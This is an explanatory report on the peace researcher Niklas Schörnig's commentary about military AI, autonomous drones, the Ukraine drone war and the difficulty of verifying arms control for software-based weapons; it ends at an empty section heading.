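# Niklas Schörnig's public commentary on military AI, drones and arms control

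## Who Niklas Schörnig is and how he addresses the public

Niklas Schörnig is a political scientist and economist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) in Germany. He studies how military technology affects international security. His subjects are drones, the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) and arms control. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, along with measures that build confidence between states. He writes academic books and articles, as well as short papers for policymakers and general readers, and he speaks to journalists.

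Berlin Science Week's speaker profile, *Niklas Schörnig* (2024), lists both disciplines, and his doctorate reflects the economics. He wrote it at PRIF on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s. Goethe University Frankfurt awarded him the degree in 2005, and he has been a research fellow at PRIF since that year, according to the biography in Schoernig and Sauer's *Emerging Technologies*, an online course unit. The unit spells his name "Schoernig", so his work appears under both spellings. A newer version, Schoernig and Sauer's *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, lists him as of May 2026 as a senior researcher at PRIF and co-head of its research group on emerging disruptive technologies, which are new technologies, such as AI and robotics, that may change how wars are fought. He also teaches regularly at Goethe University.

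His interests have changed. The older biography, whose most recent publication dates from 2014, lists military robotics alongside the military missions of Western democracies and Australian foreign policy. The 2026 version omits Australian foreign policy and adds the use of emerging technologies *for* arms control. This matters for reading his public comments, because someone who works on both the dangers of a technology and its peaceful uses will not simply call for bans.

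Much of his scholarship is joint work. He and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, published "Killer Drones: The 'Silver Bullet' of Democratic Warfare?" in the journal *Security Dialogue* in 2012. He edited *The Militant Face of Democracy* (2013) with Anna Geis and Harald Müller, and a 2022 volume on armament, arms control and AI with Thomas Reinhold. The course unit is also joint work with Sauer, so its positions are Sauer's as much as his.

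### The institute and its formats

PRIF is a foundation under public law, established in 1970 and supported by the state of Hesse and the German federal government. Since 2009 it has belonged to the Leibniz Association, a federation of German research institutes. PRIF describes its task as analysing the causes of conflicts within and between states and developing solutions. It does basic research and passes on knowledge to policymakers, the media and the public. Older publications use its German name, Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung, or HSFK.

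Public comment is therefore part of the job. According to the Leibniz Association, PRIF's researchers advise members of parliament, ministries and authorities at state and federal level, and answer questions from the media. They can choose among several outlets, and their choice affects how much of an argument reaches the reader.

Researchers use the PRIF Reports for long analyses of the background to political events and to present their findings. The PRIF Spotlight, which PRIF began in 2017 as the successor to the HSFK-Standpunkte (1993–2016), is written for a wide audience interested in peace and security. Each issue has four pages, which is enough for one main claim and the reasons for it, but rarely for technical detail or a long reply to critics.

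Schörnig wrote two of the more than ninety Spotlights that PRIF published between mid-2017 and early 2024. Colleagues wrote others close to his field. Elvira Rosert wrote in 2017 about regulating autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Alexander Koll wrote in 2019 about the American base at Ramstein and its disputed role in drone strikes. Because PRIF's commentary on drones comes from several people, a reader looking for Schörnig's own views has to check the byline.

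PRIF publishes quicker comment on the PRIF Blog. In February 2022, as violence in Ukraine escalated, the institute opened a blog series on the crisis and its consequences, which it publicised in the press release *Neue Blogreihe zum Ukrainekrieg* (2022). Before a later federal election it ran another series, on the concept of peace. PRIF explains in an annual report that the word seemed to be falling into disrepute in the debate about how to end the war in Ukraine.

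The Blog also publishes longer, less personal pieces. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), published on 27 November, is a twelve-minute read that grew out of a workshop the institute had hosted that summer. It covers military AI, drones and arms control, all within Schörnig's field, but the byline reads "PRIF Blog", so this report attributes its judgements to the Blog. The distinction between the Blog and the Spotlight series has also become less clear. In December 2025, a PRIF post reproduced in home.social's *#prifspotlight* directed readers of a new Spotlight to the Blog.

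Radio and press interviews reach people who would never open either series. Schörnig has less control in an interview, though, because a journalist chooses the question and an editor usually chooses the headline.

### His public output since 2013

Schörnig's work for a wider public includes:

- 5 September 2013: a conversation about armed drones on Deutschlandfunk, a national public radio station.
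- 2014: "Automatisierte Kriegsführung" (Automated warfare), an article in the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*.
- 2018: a policy paper on military uses of AI beyond "killer robots", the popular name for autonomous weapons.
- 2019: Spotlight 11/2019, "Dunkle Wolken am offenen Himmel" (Dark clouds in the open sky), on whether the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which provides for observation flights over other members' territory.
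- 2022: Spotlight 1/2022, "AI for Arms Control", on AI as an aid to verification, the checking of whether the parties to an agreement keep it.
- 22 April 2024: a contribution to Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, on world military spending.
- 2024: an appearance as a speaker at Berlin Science Week.
- May 2026: the current version of the course unit with Sauer.

These items differ a good deal in how much of his reasoning they show. PRIF offers both Spotlights in full as free PDFs. The course unit is online, and PRIF's staff produced its videos and simplified versions of its text. For the Deutsche Welle contribution, the entry in PRIF's (2024) list of media appearances gives only the date, the broadcaster's name and a headline, which puts global military spending at 2.4 trillion dollars. The entry is evidence that journalists consult Schörnig on more than drones, but it does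 not show what he thinks about the figure. Similarly, the subtitle of the 2014 article is a question about how much room for decision is left to the human, and it does not indicate his answer.

The Deutschlandfunk conversation falls in between. It aired at nine in the evening in the series *Studiozeit*, after a conference at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, a research institute of Goethe University in Bad Homburg. The journalist Mirko Smiljanic discussed the aircraft with three of the conference participants: Schörnig, a peace researcher; Lieutenant General Martin Schelleis, who commanded the air force's operational units; and Bernhard Koch, an ethicist at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg.

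The subject was of interest because Germany's project for a large reconnaissance drone, the Euro Hawk, had just collapsed in embarrassment and a federal election was close. Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften's *Drohnen* (2013), the announcement of the broadcast, predicted that the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, would press on with the drone programme after the vote at the latest, now with the armed Predator in view. It also describes a scene in which soldiers somewhere in Germany sit at monitors, steer drones over crisis regions, occasionally press a red button, and go home in the afternoon to play with their children. The text calls this "Töten im Schichtbetrieb" (killing in shifts). It asks whether the Geneva Conventions still cover such missions and whether killing by drone can be justified politically, legally and ethically.

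The announcement links to a transcript and a podcast but contains none of the speakers' answers, so it doesn't show which side Schörnig took. It does show what concerned the German debate in 2013. The worry is about a person who kills from a safe distance, and nobody asks what happens if that person is no longer involved in the decision. The title of Schörnig's article a year later raises that question.

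### One drone, three stages

One drone can illustrate most of the vocabulary in this debate. An army might buy it for surveillance, later arm it, and finally equip it with software that recognises targets.

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that someone steers remotely or that flies partly by itself. Drones range from hobbyists' quadcopters to machines that cost millions. CNTR Monitor's *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), a chapter in a report on arms control research, sorts them by size, payload, altitude and endurance. The imagined aircraft belongs to the middle class. It flies below 9,000 metres and stays up for several hours to two or three days. A crew on the ground controls it by radio or satellite. In the first stage, it carries cameras and sends back pictures.

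The army then mounts missiles under the wings. The airframe and crew may stay the same, but the crew can now kill what it sees. According to the CNTR Monitor, only the United States had used armed drones by 2003, but twenty countries had by 2023. A human still picks the target and fires, as in the scene from 2013.

What counts as a drone is disputed. Some unmanned aircraft fly home after a mission, while others, which the military calls loitering munitions, circle over an area, look for a target and destroy themselves in hitting it. Russia and the United States disagreed over a related point under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a now defunct ban on certain land-based missiles. Russia argued that American combat drones resembled cruise missiles and were therefore banned. The United States replied that a drone, unlike a cruise missile, comes back and flies again. The German government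 draws a similar line between single-use munitions and reusable aircraft. The CNTR Monitor comments that states rarely choose technical definitions without a political motive. The missile dispute supports this, since each side's definition suited its own arsenal.

In the third stage the army installs the recognition software. The program scans the video, draws a box around a vehicle and labels it as a probable tank. The operator looks at the box and decides whether to fire. This is called decision support, in which software sorts data or proposes targets and options while a human formally decides. An operator with time and other sources of information can reject a bad proposal, but one who receives proposals faster than anyone could check them contributes much less to the decision, despite still pressing the button.

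The aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon once the army also lets the program fire by itself, so that after activation it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone looks the same from outside. Armies have a practical reason to take this step, because an enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. A drone that needs no instructions is harder to stop that way. The CNTR Monitor describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, in which jamming creates pressure for more automation and automated attackers create pressure for automated defences.

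Military AI is a much broader term than autonomous weapon. It covers any military use of AI, and the Blog's 2026 article lists logistics, training and data analysis as well as identifying and ranking targets. If the army uses a program to predict when the drone's engine will need repair, that is military AI too, although the program plays no part in any decision to shoot. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover that program, or the decision support of the third stage, however heavily the operator relied on it.

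Almost nothing in a drone needs to be military in origin. Its cameras, its processors and the methods behind its recognition software are all dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The defence industry drove most weapons innovation during the Cold War, but according to PRIF Blog, many of the most relevant technologies now come from the civilian sphere. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a set of export rules among supplier countries, restricts drones that exceed a certain flight time and can cope with winds of force 6 or more. But a rule strict enough to keep every useful part from every army would also affect farmers, film crews and rescue services.

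If two hostile neighbours owned such drones and agreed never to let the software fire by itself, that would be arms control. Verification would be the hard part. Inspectors can count aircraft and look for missiles under the wings, but the forbidden feature is a software setting that a technician could change after the inspectors leave.

The example of the neighbours also illustrates crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first or quickly. In the first stage, the drone may well help, because a nervous government can afford to wait if the pictures show that the other side's tanks are still in their depots. Once the drones are armed and software shortens the time between sighting and strike, waiting becomes riskier, because each government could lose its forces before it has decided what to do. According to the PRIF Blog article, arms control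 produces crisis stability mainly by slowing decisions and helping adversaries communicate and exchange information, whereas AI in its supporting role speeds up military decisions. Two armies can feel this pressure even without autonomous weapons, if the humans at the triggers on both sides are working from a list that a machine refreshes every few seconds.

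## Military AI beyond "killer robots", and drones in Ukraine

Schörnig raised the problem of speed in 2018, when most public debate about military AI concerned autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military: More than Killer Robots* (Schörnig, 2018) is a policy paper of about four pages in a collection on AI policy available from Stiftung Mercator (2018), a German foundation. He uses much of the paper to explain the field to readers with a general interest in AI.

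### The 2018 policy paper

Schörnig starts with competition between states. Vladimir Putin told Russian school students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a Chinese plan forecast that China would lead the field by 2030. Most national AI strategies dealt mainly with civilian uses. This does not reassure Schörnig, because so much of the technology is dual use that progress in civilian AI also changes the armed forces.

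He first names automation, which ranges from single tasks to whole systems that behave "autonomously" (his quotation marks). Drones could already take off and land by themselves, even on an aircraft carrier. He then names the networking of sensors and weapons, along with the software that analyses the resulting data. He notes that Germany's F124 frigates can track more than 1,000 airborne targets at once, up to 400 kilometres away. He also lists swarming, in which many drones coordinate their movements, but doesn't return to it.

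None of these examples involves a weapon that picks its own target. The frigate example is the most useful for the rest of his argument. No officer can follow a thousand tracks by eye, so software has to sort them long before anyone considers firing.

Schörnig then summarises the debate among states in Geneva over autonomous weapons under the CCW. Critics held that a computer cannot apply international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and that letting an algorithm decide on life and death is ethically untenable. Russia considered talk of a ban premature. The United States thought autonomous weapons might even improve compliance with the law. Schörnig himself complains that the Geneva talks neglect further problems created by the spread of military software.

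Schörnig describes two risks that apply across the uses on his list. The first is the growing speed of military decisions. The second is an army's growing dependence on algorithms, which makes unforeseen behavior more likely and gives an enemy more to attack. He asks whether such systems would still work under the extreme conditions of a crisis and whether they would withstand manipulation from outside. He mentions that attackers have broken into systems once considered secure, but he doesn't name any.

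The course unit he wrote with Frank Sauer explains the technical reasons in more detail. It cites the AI expert Gary Marcus, who in 2018 called machine learning greedy (it needs a great deal of data), brittle (it fails badly at tasks outside its training), opaque and shallow. Much better systems have since replaced the ones Marcus had in mind, but brittleness is still a particular worry in war because the enemy has every reason to create situations missing from the training data. Schoernig and Sauer also report that some experts fear a state fighting for its survival would use military AI before anyone had properly tested it.

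In the policy paper, Schörnig also sees some benefit in AI, which he expects to help with verification. He wants policymakers, researchers and military officials to discuss the pros and cons "more deeply and openly". He also wants states to redouble their efforts to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons, and to involve the industry representatives who had spoken out against such weapons, because the talks could use their technical expertise.

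These requests fit rather oddly with the rest of the paper. He has argued that killer robots are only part of the problem, yet his one concrete request is about killer robots, and a ban on them would not cover the frigate's software. He proposes only a discussion to address the problem of speed. Citing work by Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann, he recalls that arms control used to aim at slowing critical processes down, but he doesn't suggest what such a measure would look like for software.

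### What has changed since 2018

The paper's account of the technology is now out of date. In August 2020 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set an AI-controlled fighter jet against a human Air Force pilot in a simulated dogfight, and the AI won five to nil. Swarming, a single word on Schörnig's list, has since reached the battlefield.

His PRIF colleague Thomas Reinhold reports in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (2026) that by the autumn of 2025 both armies in Ukraine had used swarms of small drones to scout, find targets and strike. Many drones navigate by themselves, and some can identify targets in a rudimentary way. Ukraine has fitted AI to commercial drones, sometimes with publicly available tools, and Russia has experimented with AI in its Shahed attack drones to improve how they select and track targets. Software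 also simulates courses of action, manages supplies and helps evacuate casualties. Developers improve these systems in cycles of weeks, while the fighting goes on. That comes close to the situation the experts feared, in which a country at war cannot wait for thorough tests.

There are now reports of machines that kill without a human decision. In June 2026 a Ukrainian arms manufacturer claimed that this had already happened in a trial near Bakhmut, where uncrewed aircraft attacked soldiers, according to ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026). Two months later Niemeyer (2026), in *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet*, wrote that a Russian drone which killed three Ukrainians near Zaporizhzhia in July had chosen its own course of action. The manufacturer stands to gain from the attention, and in the second case "course of action" might mean the choice of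 victims or only the way the drone approached them. Still, the autonomous weapon that diplomats discussed in 2018 as a future problem is at least very close to routine use.

Industry has changed too. In 2018 Schörnig could see it as a source of experts who would speak against autonomous weapons. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the German company Helsing was supplying AI-equipped combat drones to Ukraine and was about to supply the German army. If a government followed his advice today, the companies it involved would include some that sell military AI.

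Schörnig's criticism that the debate neglects everything other than killer robots is now partly out of date. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the international conversation has widened since 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Reports from Gaza and Ukraine in 2025 drew policymakers' attention to decision support in particular, and the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. But Leon Oelschläger argues in *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), an article in the German political monthly *Blätter*, that armies increasingly leave the choice of targets to technology while hardly anyone discusses the ethical and legal questions. Both accounts can be right, since informal exchanges among diplomats need not lead to much public debate.

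### The argument from speed

In the policy paper the argument from speed takes up two short paragraphs, so it helps to spell out the steps.

Networked sensors deliver more data than before, and software turns the data into proposals faster than a human staff could. The person who judges these proposals must decide "in ever less time" while taking more and more information into account. Schörnig writes about military decisions in general, but proposed targets are the clearest case.

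Suppose that one officer checks proposed targets for eight hours without a break. If the software proposes 20 targets, the officer has 24 minutes for each, enough to look at older images, ring the nearest unit and ask whether a building is still a school. If it proposes 100, the officer has 4.8 minutes for each, which may be enough only for the picture on the screen and one other source.

The army could still spend 24 minutes on each of 100 targets if it assigned five officers to the 40 hours of work per shift. But such software is attractive partly because it saves staff, so an army that buys it may well be reluctant to hire four more people to check the results.

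A better objection is that minutes are a poor measure of care. If the software has already collected the older images and marked the school, five minutes may allow as thorough a check as 24 did before. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on global risks, reports that supporters of decision-support software expect it to make targeting more accurate and perhaps lower casualties. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the officer can see. An officer who gets a well-prepared file cannot easily notice what the software left out, and finding out takes time that the software was meant to save.

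Schörnig then extends the argument from single targets to crises. He argues that people who must decide this fast cannot critically examine the crisis they are in, and that this undermines strategic stability between opponents, of which crisis stability is a part. He also describes a feedback loop in which an army hands more processes over to computers so that it can still decide under time pressure. That speeds things up again, and its opponent has to respond in kind.

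Much of the argument depends on this loop. A computer that does an hour's staff work in one minute could give a government 59 more minutes to think, but the government would take that time only if it believed the other side wouldn't attack in the meantime. Rivals that have some trust in each other, or that both keep to a rule, might therefore have very fast software and come to no harm, while rivals that expect the worst will use the saved time to act sooner. The danger comes from the software and the political relationship together, which is a reason to seek a remedy in arms control as well as in better engineering.

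In the course unit, Schörnig and Sauer warn that if machines find, select and attack targets without a pause, humans may no longer be able to step in when something goes wrong. The result could be a "flash war", an unwanted escalation too fast for anyone to stop. To show that this is not a distant prospect, they describe a demonstration at the 2019 Dubai Airshow, where General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite spotted the ship, the data passed to surveillance aircraft and command posts, and a destroyer received the order to fire a missile. A human made a decision at only one point in the chain.

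The demonstration is good evidence that an attack can run at this speed. It is weaker evidence that speed turns crises into wars, since it was a simulation and a human still had to approve the shot. Schörnig and Sauer support the claim about crises by reasoning about what could happen, without giving a real case. The war in Ukraine doesn't provide one either. The two sides were already at war when most of this software arrived, so neither had to decide whether to strike first. The war is a good place to study how little time people have to judge a target, and it could show the other danger Schörnig and Sauer mention, escalation within a war to higher levels of violence.

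Schörnig's institute has since taken up the same theme. The CNTR Monitor 2025, a yearbook on technology and arms control from PRIF and the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen, includes a chapter called "Warfare at machine speed". PRIF's announcement (2025) lists him among sixteen authors but doesn't match authors to chapters. PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025*, a notice from a research group in Darmstadt, names authors for only one chapter, on the geopolitical innovation race, by Christian Reuter and Stefka Schmid. Since neither source shows who wrote the chapter on machine speed, it can't count as evidence of Schörnig's views.

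PRIF itself warns in the announcement that AI can cause instability by speeding up combat. Malte Göttsche, one of the editors, explains there that the volume deals with technologies already in use or soon to be, because gloomy scenarios of fully automated wars often dominate the discussion. Schörnig had asked for much the same shift of attention seven years earlier.

### Drones in Ukraine

Schörnig has published on drones since at least 2012, but it is hard to find a signed article or interview of his on the drone war in Ukraine. In one sentence of the December 2025 version of the course unit, he and Sauer write that an unprecedented number of remotely piloted vehicles characterises Russia's war against Ukraine. These include expensive weapons platforms and cheap one-way systems, many of which began as commercial quadcopters.

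The figures support what they say about drone numbers. Ukraine produced about 1.3 million small drones in 2024 and delivered them to its forces, or about 3,500 a day, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures cited by Capaul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg* (2025). Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, puts Ukraine's supply at around 9,000 a day in a study featured in RUSI's *The Dronization of War*, but his estimate covers drones of all kinds, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Capaul also cites an estimate that drones were causing some 70 per cent of both sides' personnel losses by mid-2025.

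That last number is for drones in general, including quadcopters that pilots steer by video, and doesn't show how many chose their own targets. According to Kryzhanivska (2025), in *Drohnenkrieg in der Ukraine*, there were still few advanced AI systems in the summer of 2025, so "remotely piloted" was a fair description of most drones when Schoernig and Sauer used it. It is already less accurate, since Fuchs (2026) reported in *KI am Schlachtfeld* in November 2026 that both sides were increasingly using AI to help fly their masses of drones.

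Schoernig and Sauer call a technology disruptive if it could overturn the established order of power, for example by letting smaller states leapfrog stronger ones. The use of drones in Ukraine is a fair test of this idea, and the result so far is mixed. Kryzhanivska considers drones indispensable but sees no decisive breakthrough from them. An expert quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's improved defence partly to drones, but more to the way Ukraine now combines them with infantry and artillery. Russia also has large numbers of drones, which limits Ukraine's ability to leapfrog it.

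Schörnig and Sauer also doubt that drones should still be called "emerging". They think it fair to assume that more than 100 countries have developed or bought military drones, and that around 40 had armed ones in the early 2020s. They add that keeping count has become almost impossible without classified sources.

The sentence on Ukraine contains no lesson for Germany, but Tollast offers one for NATO armies in general: they could not build up a drone arsenal on the Ukrainian model without overcoming several dependencies on China, including one for semiconductors. Working on the same questions does not mean that Schörnig shares this view or Reinhold's.

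### The case for autonomous weapons

People who have to fight this war tend to see autonomy differently. In an Associated Press interview published in January 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step and said Ukraine was doing a lot of research in that direction.

Schoernig and Sauer themselves set out strong military reasons for such a step. An enemy can jam the radio link of a remotely piloted drone, use it to find the aircraft, or try to take control. The signal also takes time to arrive, up to several seconds by satellite, and the operator then has to understand the picture, decide and send a command. Those seconds or minutes can determine whether the army hits its target or loses the drone. Schoernig and Sauer regard this delay, more than jamming, as the main motive for autonomy.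 An army could make its links more robust by passing the signal along a chain of relays within sight of one another, but each command would still have to wait for a human.

These considerations are urgent for a country under attack. If a drone loses its link, a Russian vehicle may be free to drive on, and Ukraine cannot assume that Russia will hold back if Ukraine does.

Schoernig and Sauer offer something like a reply to Fedorov in the course unit, though they don't mention him. They write that autonomy in a weapon is "not necessarily problematic", because armed forces have used it for decades to shoot down incoming munitions and save lives, for example with the Phalanx gun on American warships. They are concerned with who or what the weapon attacks, where and when. In their view, a machine may fire at a missile by itself within suitable limits of time and place, but humans have to decide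 in a cluttered environment, and above all where force could endanger human life.

This reply is compatible with more of Fedorov's position than the word "ban" in the 2018 paper might suggest. It would allow Ukraine to build an interceptor that hunts Shahed drones without human approval. It would probably also allow much of the autonomy used to counter jamming. If an operator picks out a tank, the link fails and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone, a human has still selected the target, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition Schörnig and Sauer use.

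The delay is a harder problem, because part of it is the time spent selecting the target. To get rid of it, an army has to let the machine choose. Schoernig and Sauer object to this, reporting that few if any technical experts believe a machine can reliably tell combatants from civilians, since the difference often depends on context and social meaning. The reports from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia don't refute this, because a drone can find and kill people without being able to tell whether the law allows it.

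They also describe an objection that better software would not remove. Some researchers argue that soldiers have human dignity too, and that a machine which reduces them to data points violates it even if it never hits a civilian. Fedorov's supporters could reply that firing a shell blindly into a trench shows no more respect for the soldiers in it. On a stretch of front with no civilians nearby, most of the legal concerns would disappear, and the main dispute would be whether it matters that a person chose which soldier to kill.

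## Limiting new weapons before they spread

In preventive arms control, experts assess a military technology and states limit it before armies deploy it widely, because an army that relies on a weapon in wartime will rarely agree to give it up. In their course unit, Schörnig and Sauer describe it as restrictions based on the predicted threat from an emerging technology, and they associate it above all with the physicist Jürgen Altmann.

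In Altmann's version, analysts first establish what a technology can do and how armed forces would probably use it. They then ask whether those uses would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, and whether the technology would make crises less stable, start an arms race or spread easily. They also consider whether it would endanger people, society or the environment even in peacetime. Finally, they propose limits and a way to check compliance. The limits can apply at different stages. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop such weapons, whereas the nuclear test ban of 1996 applies only to test explosions. Basic research usually remains unrestricted because it is often impossible to tell a military purpose from a civilian one in a laboratory.

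The standard example is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995, when hardly any army had them, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the same treaty. Disarmament removes weapons that armies already own, as when the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Export control restricts who may buy a weapon but lets the seller keep its own. International humanitarian law restricts how soldiers may use any weapon and obliges many states to review whether new ones are legal. But each state conducts its own review, and a legal weapon can still make a crisis more dangerous.

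### How far Schörnig relies on the idea

Schörnig uses the idea more than he defends it. In the course unit, the term comes up mainly in connection with nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Altmann considered nanotechnology an ideal candidate for early limits, but no one has seriously tried to regulate its military uses. Schörnig and Sauer suggest this is partly because civilian industry also wants the new materials, and the applications are so varied that restricting nanotechnology as such would be counterproductive. They add that many politicians find ideas such as "smart dust", a network of sensors each smaller than a cubic millimetre, too far-fetched to spend time on. Any preventive approach faces this last problem, because a warning early enough to help tends to sound like science fiction, and some army may already have the weapon by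 the time the warning sounds plausible.

Of the works Schörnig wrote alone, the 2018 policy paper comes closest to defending preventive arms control. In it, he asked states to redouble their efforts to ban autonomous weapons. This was in effect a call for preventive arms control, since such weapons mostly did not exist yet. The paper is too short, though, for the kind of assessment Altmann has in mind.

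Few countries used drones in the 2000s, but Schörnig and Sauer write that international restrictions were not possible even then. Exports, however, were already controlled. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 mostly Western states, has covered drones since 1987 because its founders expected drones to carry weapons of mass destruction. Members should normally refuse to export any drone that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The United States therefore sold its best models only to close allies such as Britain. China, which is not a member, sold its own drones worldwide, and Turkey built up a drone industry after it failed to get American models. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour more leniently.

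In *Preserve Past Achievements!*, a 2017 PRIF Report, Schörnig argued that the regime should go on covering drones, though only "for the Time Being", which suggests that he saw the rule as a stopgap. His later account with Sauer is less favorable to the rule, since it describes how restraint by some suppliers opened the market to others. An export rule may still be worth keeping if the alternative is no rule, but it can't replace a limit that both sellers and buyers accept.

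### Why counting no longer works

Traditional arms control treaties limit the number of tanks or missiles each side may have, and inspectors count them. Schoernig and Sauer call this a "futile exercise" for weapons based on new technologies, because what such a weapon can do matters more than how many there are. Autonomous weapons run on dual-use hardware and software and require no fissile material or rare chemicals, so inspectors have no warheads to count and perhaps no special factory to visit. Schoernig and Sauer add that someone might soon be able to print the hardware to order and steal the software online.

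AI in general is even harder to define. It is a function of computer code, and the same model may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. A treaty that listed forbidden models would ban many harmless uses and miss some of the dangerous ones.

Calling it "futile" to count weapons goes a bit far. The list of emerging technologies also includes hypersonic missiles, which an inspector can count. Printed weapons still take a lot of skilled handwork, according to the same course unit. Large military drones also need engines and runways, and it would be useful to know whether a neighbour owns 50 or 5,000. The narrower problem is that counting can't show who or what chooses the target.

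Two drones from the same production line can have the same airframe, missiles, camera, processor and radio, even if only the second is an autonomous weapon. An operator might steer the first one, pick the target and fire. The second might have worked the same way until last night, when a technician installed an update that lets it select and attack vehicles by itself.

The two drones have the same payload and range, so an inspector can't tell them apart by counting or measuring them. The inspector could ask to read the software, but the army has a good reason to refuse, since an enemy who knows how the program recognises a tank can work out how to fool it. Even if the army agrees, the inspector has to confirm that the aircraft runs the code shown on the screen, and the technician can reinstall the update the next morning. A trial flight with the radio link cut might reveal more, because the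 first drone should turn back while the second might attack a dummy target, but the army could disable the second drone's ability to attack without a link for the day.

A treaty could get around this by banning something both drones have, such as a processor powerful enough to recognise targets. Inspectors could, in principle, check for that. But the ban would also apply to the first drone, whose operator may need the same processor to keep it flying when the enemy jams the link. Neither Ukraine nor Russia seems likely to agree to that.

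Schörnig and Sauer would regulate the relationship between human and machine instead of the hardware. They ask who or what decides, about which target, when and under what circumstances. A rule that a human must select each target clearly distinguishes the two drones, but an inspector can't verify compliance by examining the hardware. The best evidence would probably be a log of the operator's commands, which the army that keeps it could falsify.

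### Arms control "in a coma"

Six days after the latest CCW conference ended, PRIF published a much broader assessment of arms control in its unsigned blog post on emerging technologies. People have complained since the early 2000s that arms control is in crisis. PRIF Blog concludes that by 2026 it is "at best, in a coma".

The Blog presents politics as the first obstacle to arms control, especially for conventional weapons. The United States lost interest in arms control after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Russia violated treaties in the 2010s and launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. States are now rearming, and even Germany is spending large sums on new weapons and on older types that it had considered obsolete after the Cold War. The Blog presents technology as the second obstacle. Drone innovation cycles have shrunk from years to weeks, and civilian advances in computing,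 AI and robotics reach armies faster and faster.

If technology were the main obstacle to arms control, a better-designed treaty might be enough, but if politics is, few states will join even a very good one. The exceptions that PRIF Blog names give some support to its view that politics is the bigger obstacle. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency both remain relevant although they deal with dual-use technologies, so dual use alone doesn't make arms control impossible. However, their inspectors can track materials, and there is no equivalent for a software update. Even with the political will to control military AI, states might still lack the means.

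According to the Blog, export control is the only field that still attracts international interest, because states fear what adversaries could do with new technology. It is also the kind of control that requires the least of the state imposing it. But the example of Chinese and Turkish drones suggests that other suppliers can quickly fill the gap left by such controls.

### Rules for behaviour, and for the life of an AI system

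Schoernig and Sauer write that nobody has yet had the "revolutionary idea" of rethinking arms control for these technologies. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), in Arms Control Today, presents one attempt, an initiative to have governments, AI firms and security experts jointly shape the technology before today's choices become constraints. The course unit itself outlines an alternative, which is to agree on how armies may behave rather than on how many weapons they have.

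For autonomous weapons, Schörnig and Sauer describe a two-tier approach that many participants in the Geneva talks consider promising. States would prohibit some uses. The Red Cross and numerous governments want the ban to cover all autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects nobody can foresee or control. Other uses, such as attacks on military objects, would remain legal within limits of time and place, so that humans keep meaningful control.

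For military AI in general, they point to a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and 58 states had endorsed by February 2025. Its ten measures include training users to understand a system's limits and keeping the ability to switch it off if it doesn't behave as intended.

Schörnig's co-editor Thomas Reinhold looks for controls at different stages of an AI system's life. For the second drone, two states might agree not to train its software on images of people. They could also exchange information on how they test it, keep a tamper-resistant record of every update, and store the data from each attack for investigation. With controls at several stages, a violation hidden at one might leave traces at another. PRIF Blog mentions that AI companies already apply a control of this general kind, though no treaty requires it. They build safeguards into their most capable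 models so that users can't obtain instructions for chemical weapons.

Most of these stages take place inside the computers of an army or its suppliers, so the main objection is that rivals will not accept limits they cannot check. Altmann takes this objection seriously. In his slides for ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament, he reasons that without reliable verification each side suspects the other of cheating, which gives each a motive to cheat. For example, an army that believes its enemy has installed the update will want to install it too.

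The objection is weaker when armies lose little by following a rule. An army wants to be able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon whether or not its rivals can do the same. States accepted the ban on blinding lasers even though it has no inspectors. But as Schoernig and Sauer point out, those lasers were an exotic niche weapon, whereas armed forces compare autonomy with the combustion engine and sometimes with gunpowder. A rule that a human must select every target would take away the speed that armies want from autonomy, so it is the kind of rule they are least likely to keep without verification.

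Péczeli (2024) argues more modestly in *The Washington Quarterly* that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but should not try to limit their development. The Metis Institute (2020), a German research institute where Sauer is head of research, rejects the sceptics' stronger claim that arms control is possible only when nobody needs it. It concedes that friends do not need arms control and that enemies at war can hardly achieve it, but many tense relationships fall in between. Preventive limits would have to come from states in such relationships, and Russia and Ukraine are already at war.

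### The CCW talks after November 2026

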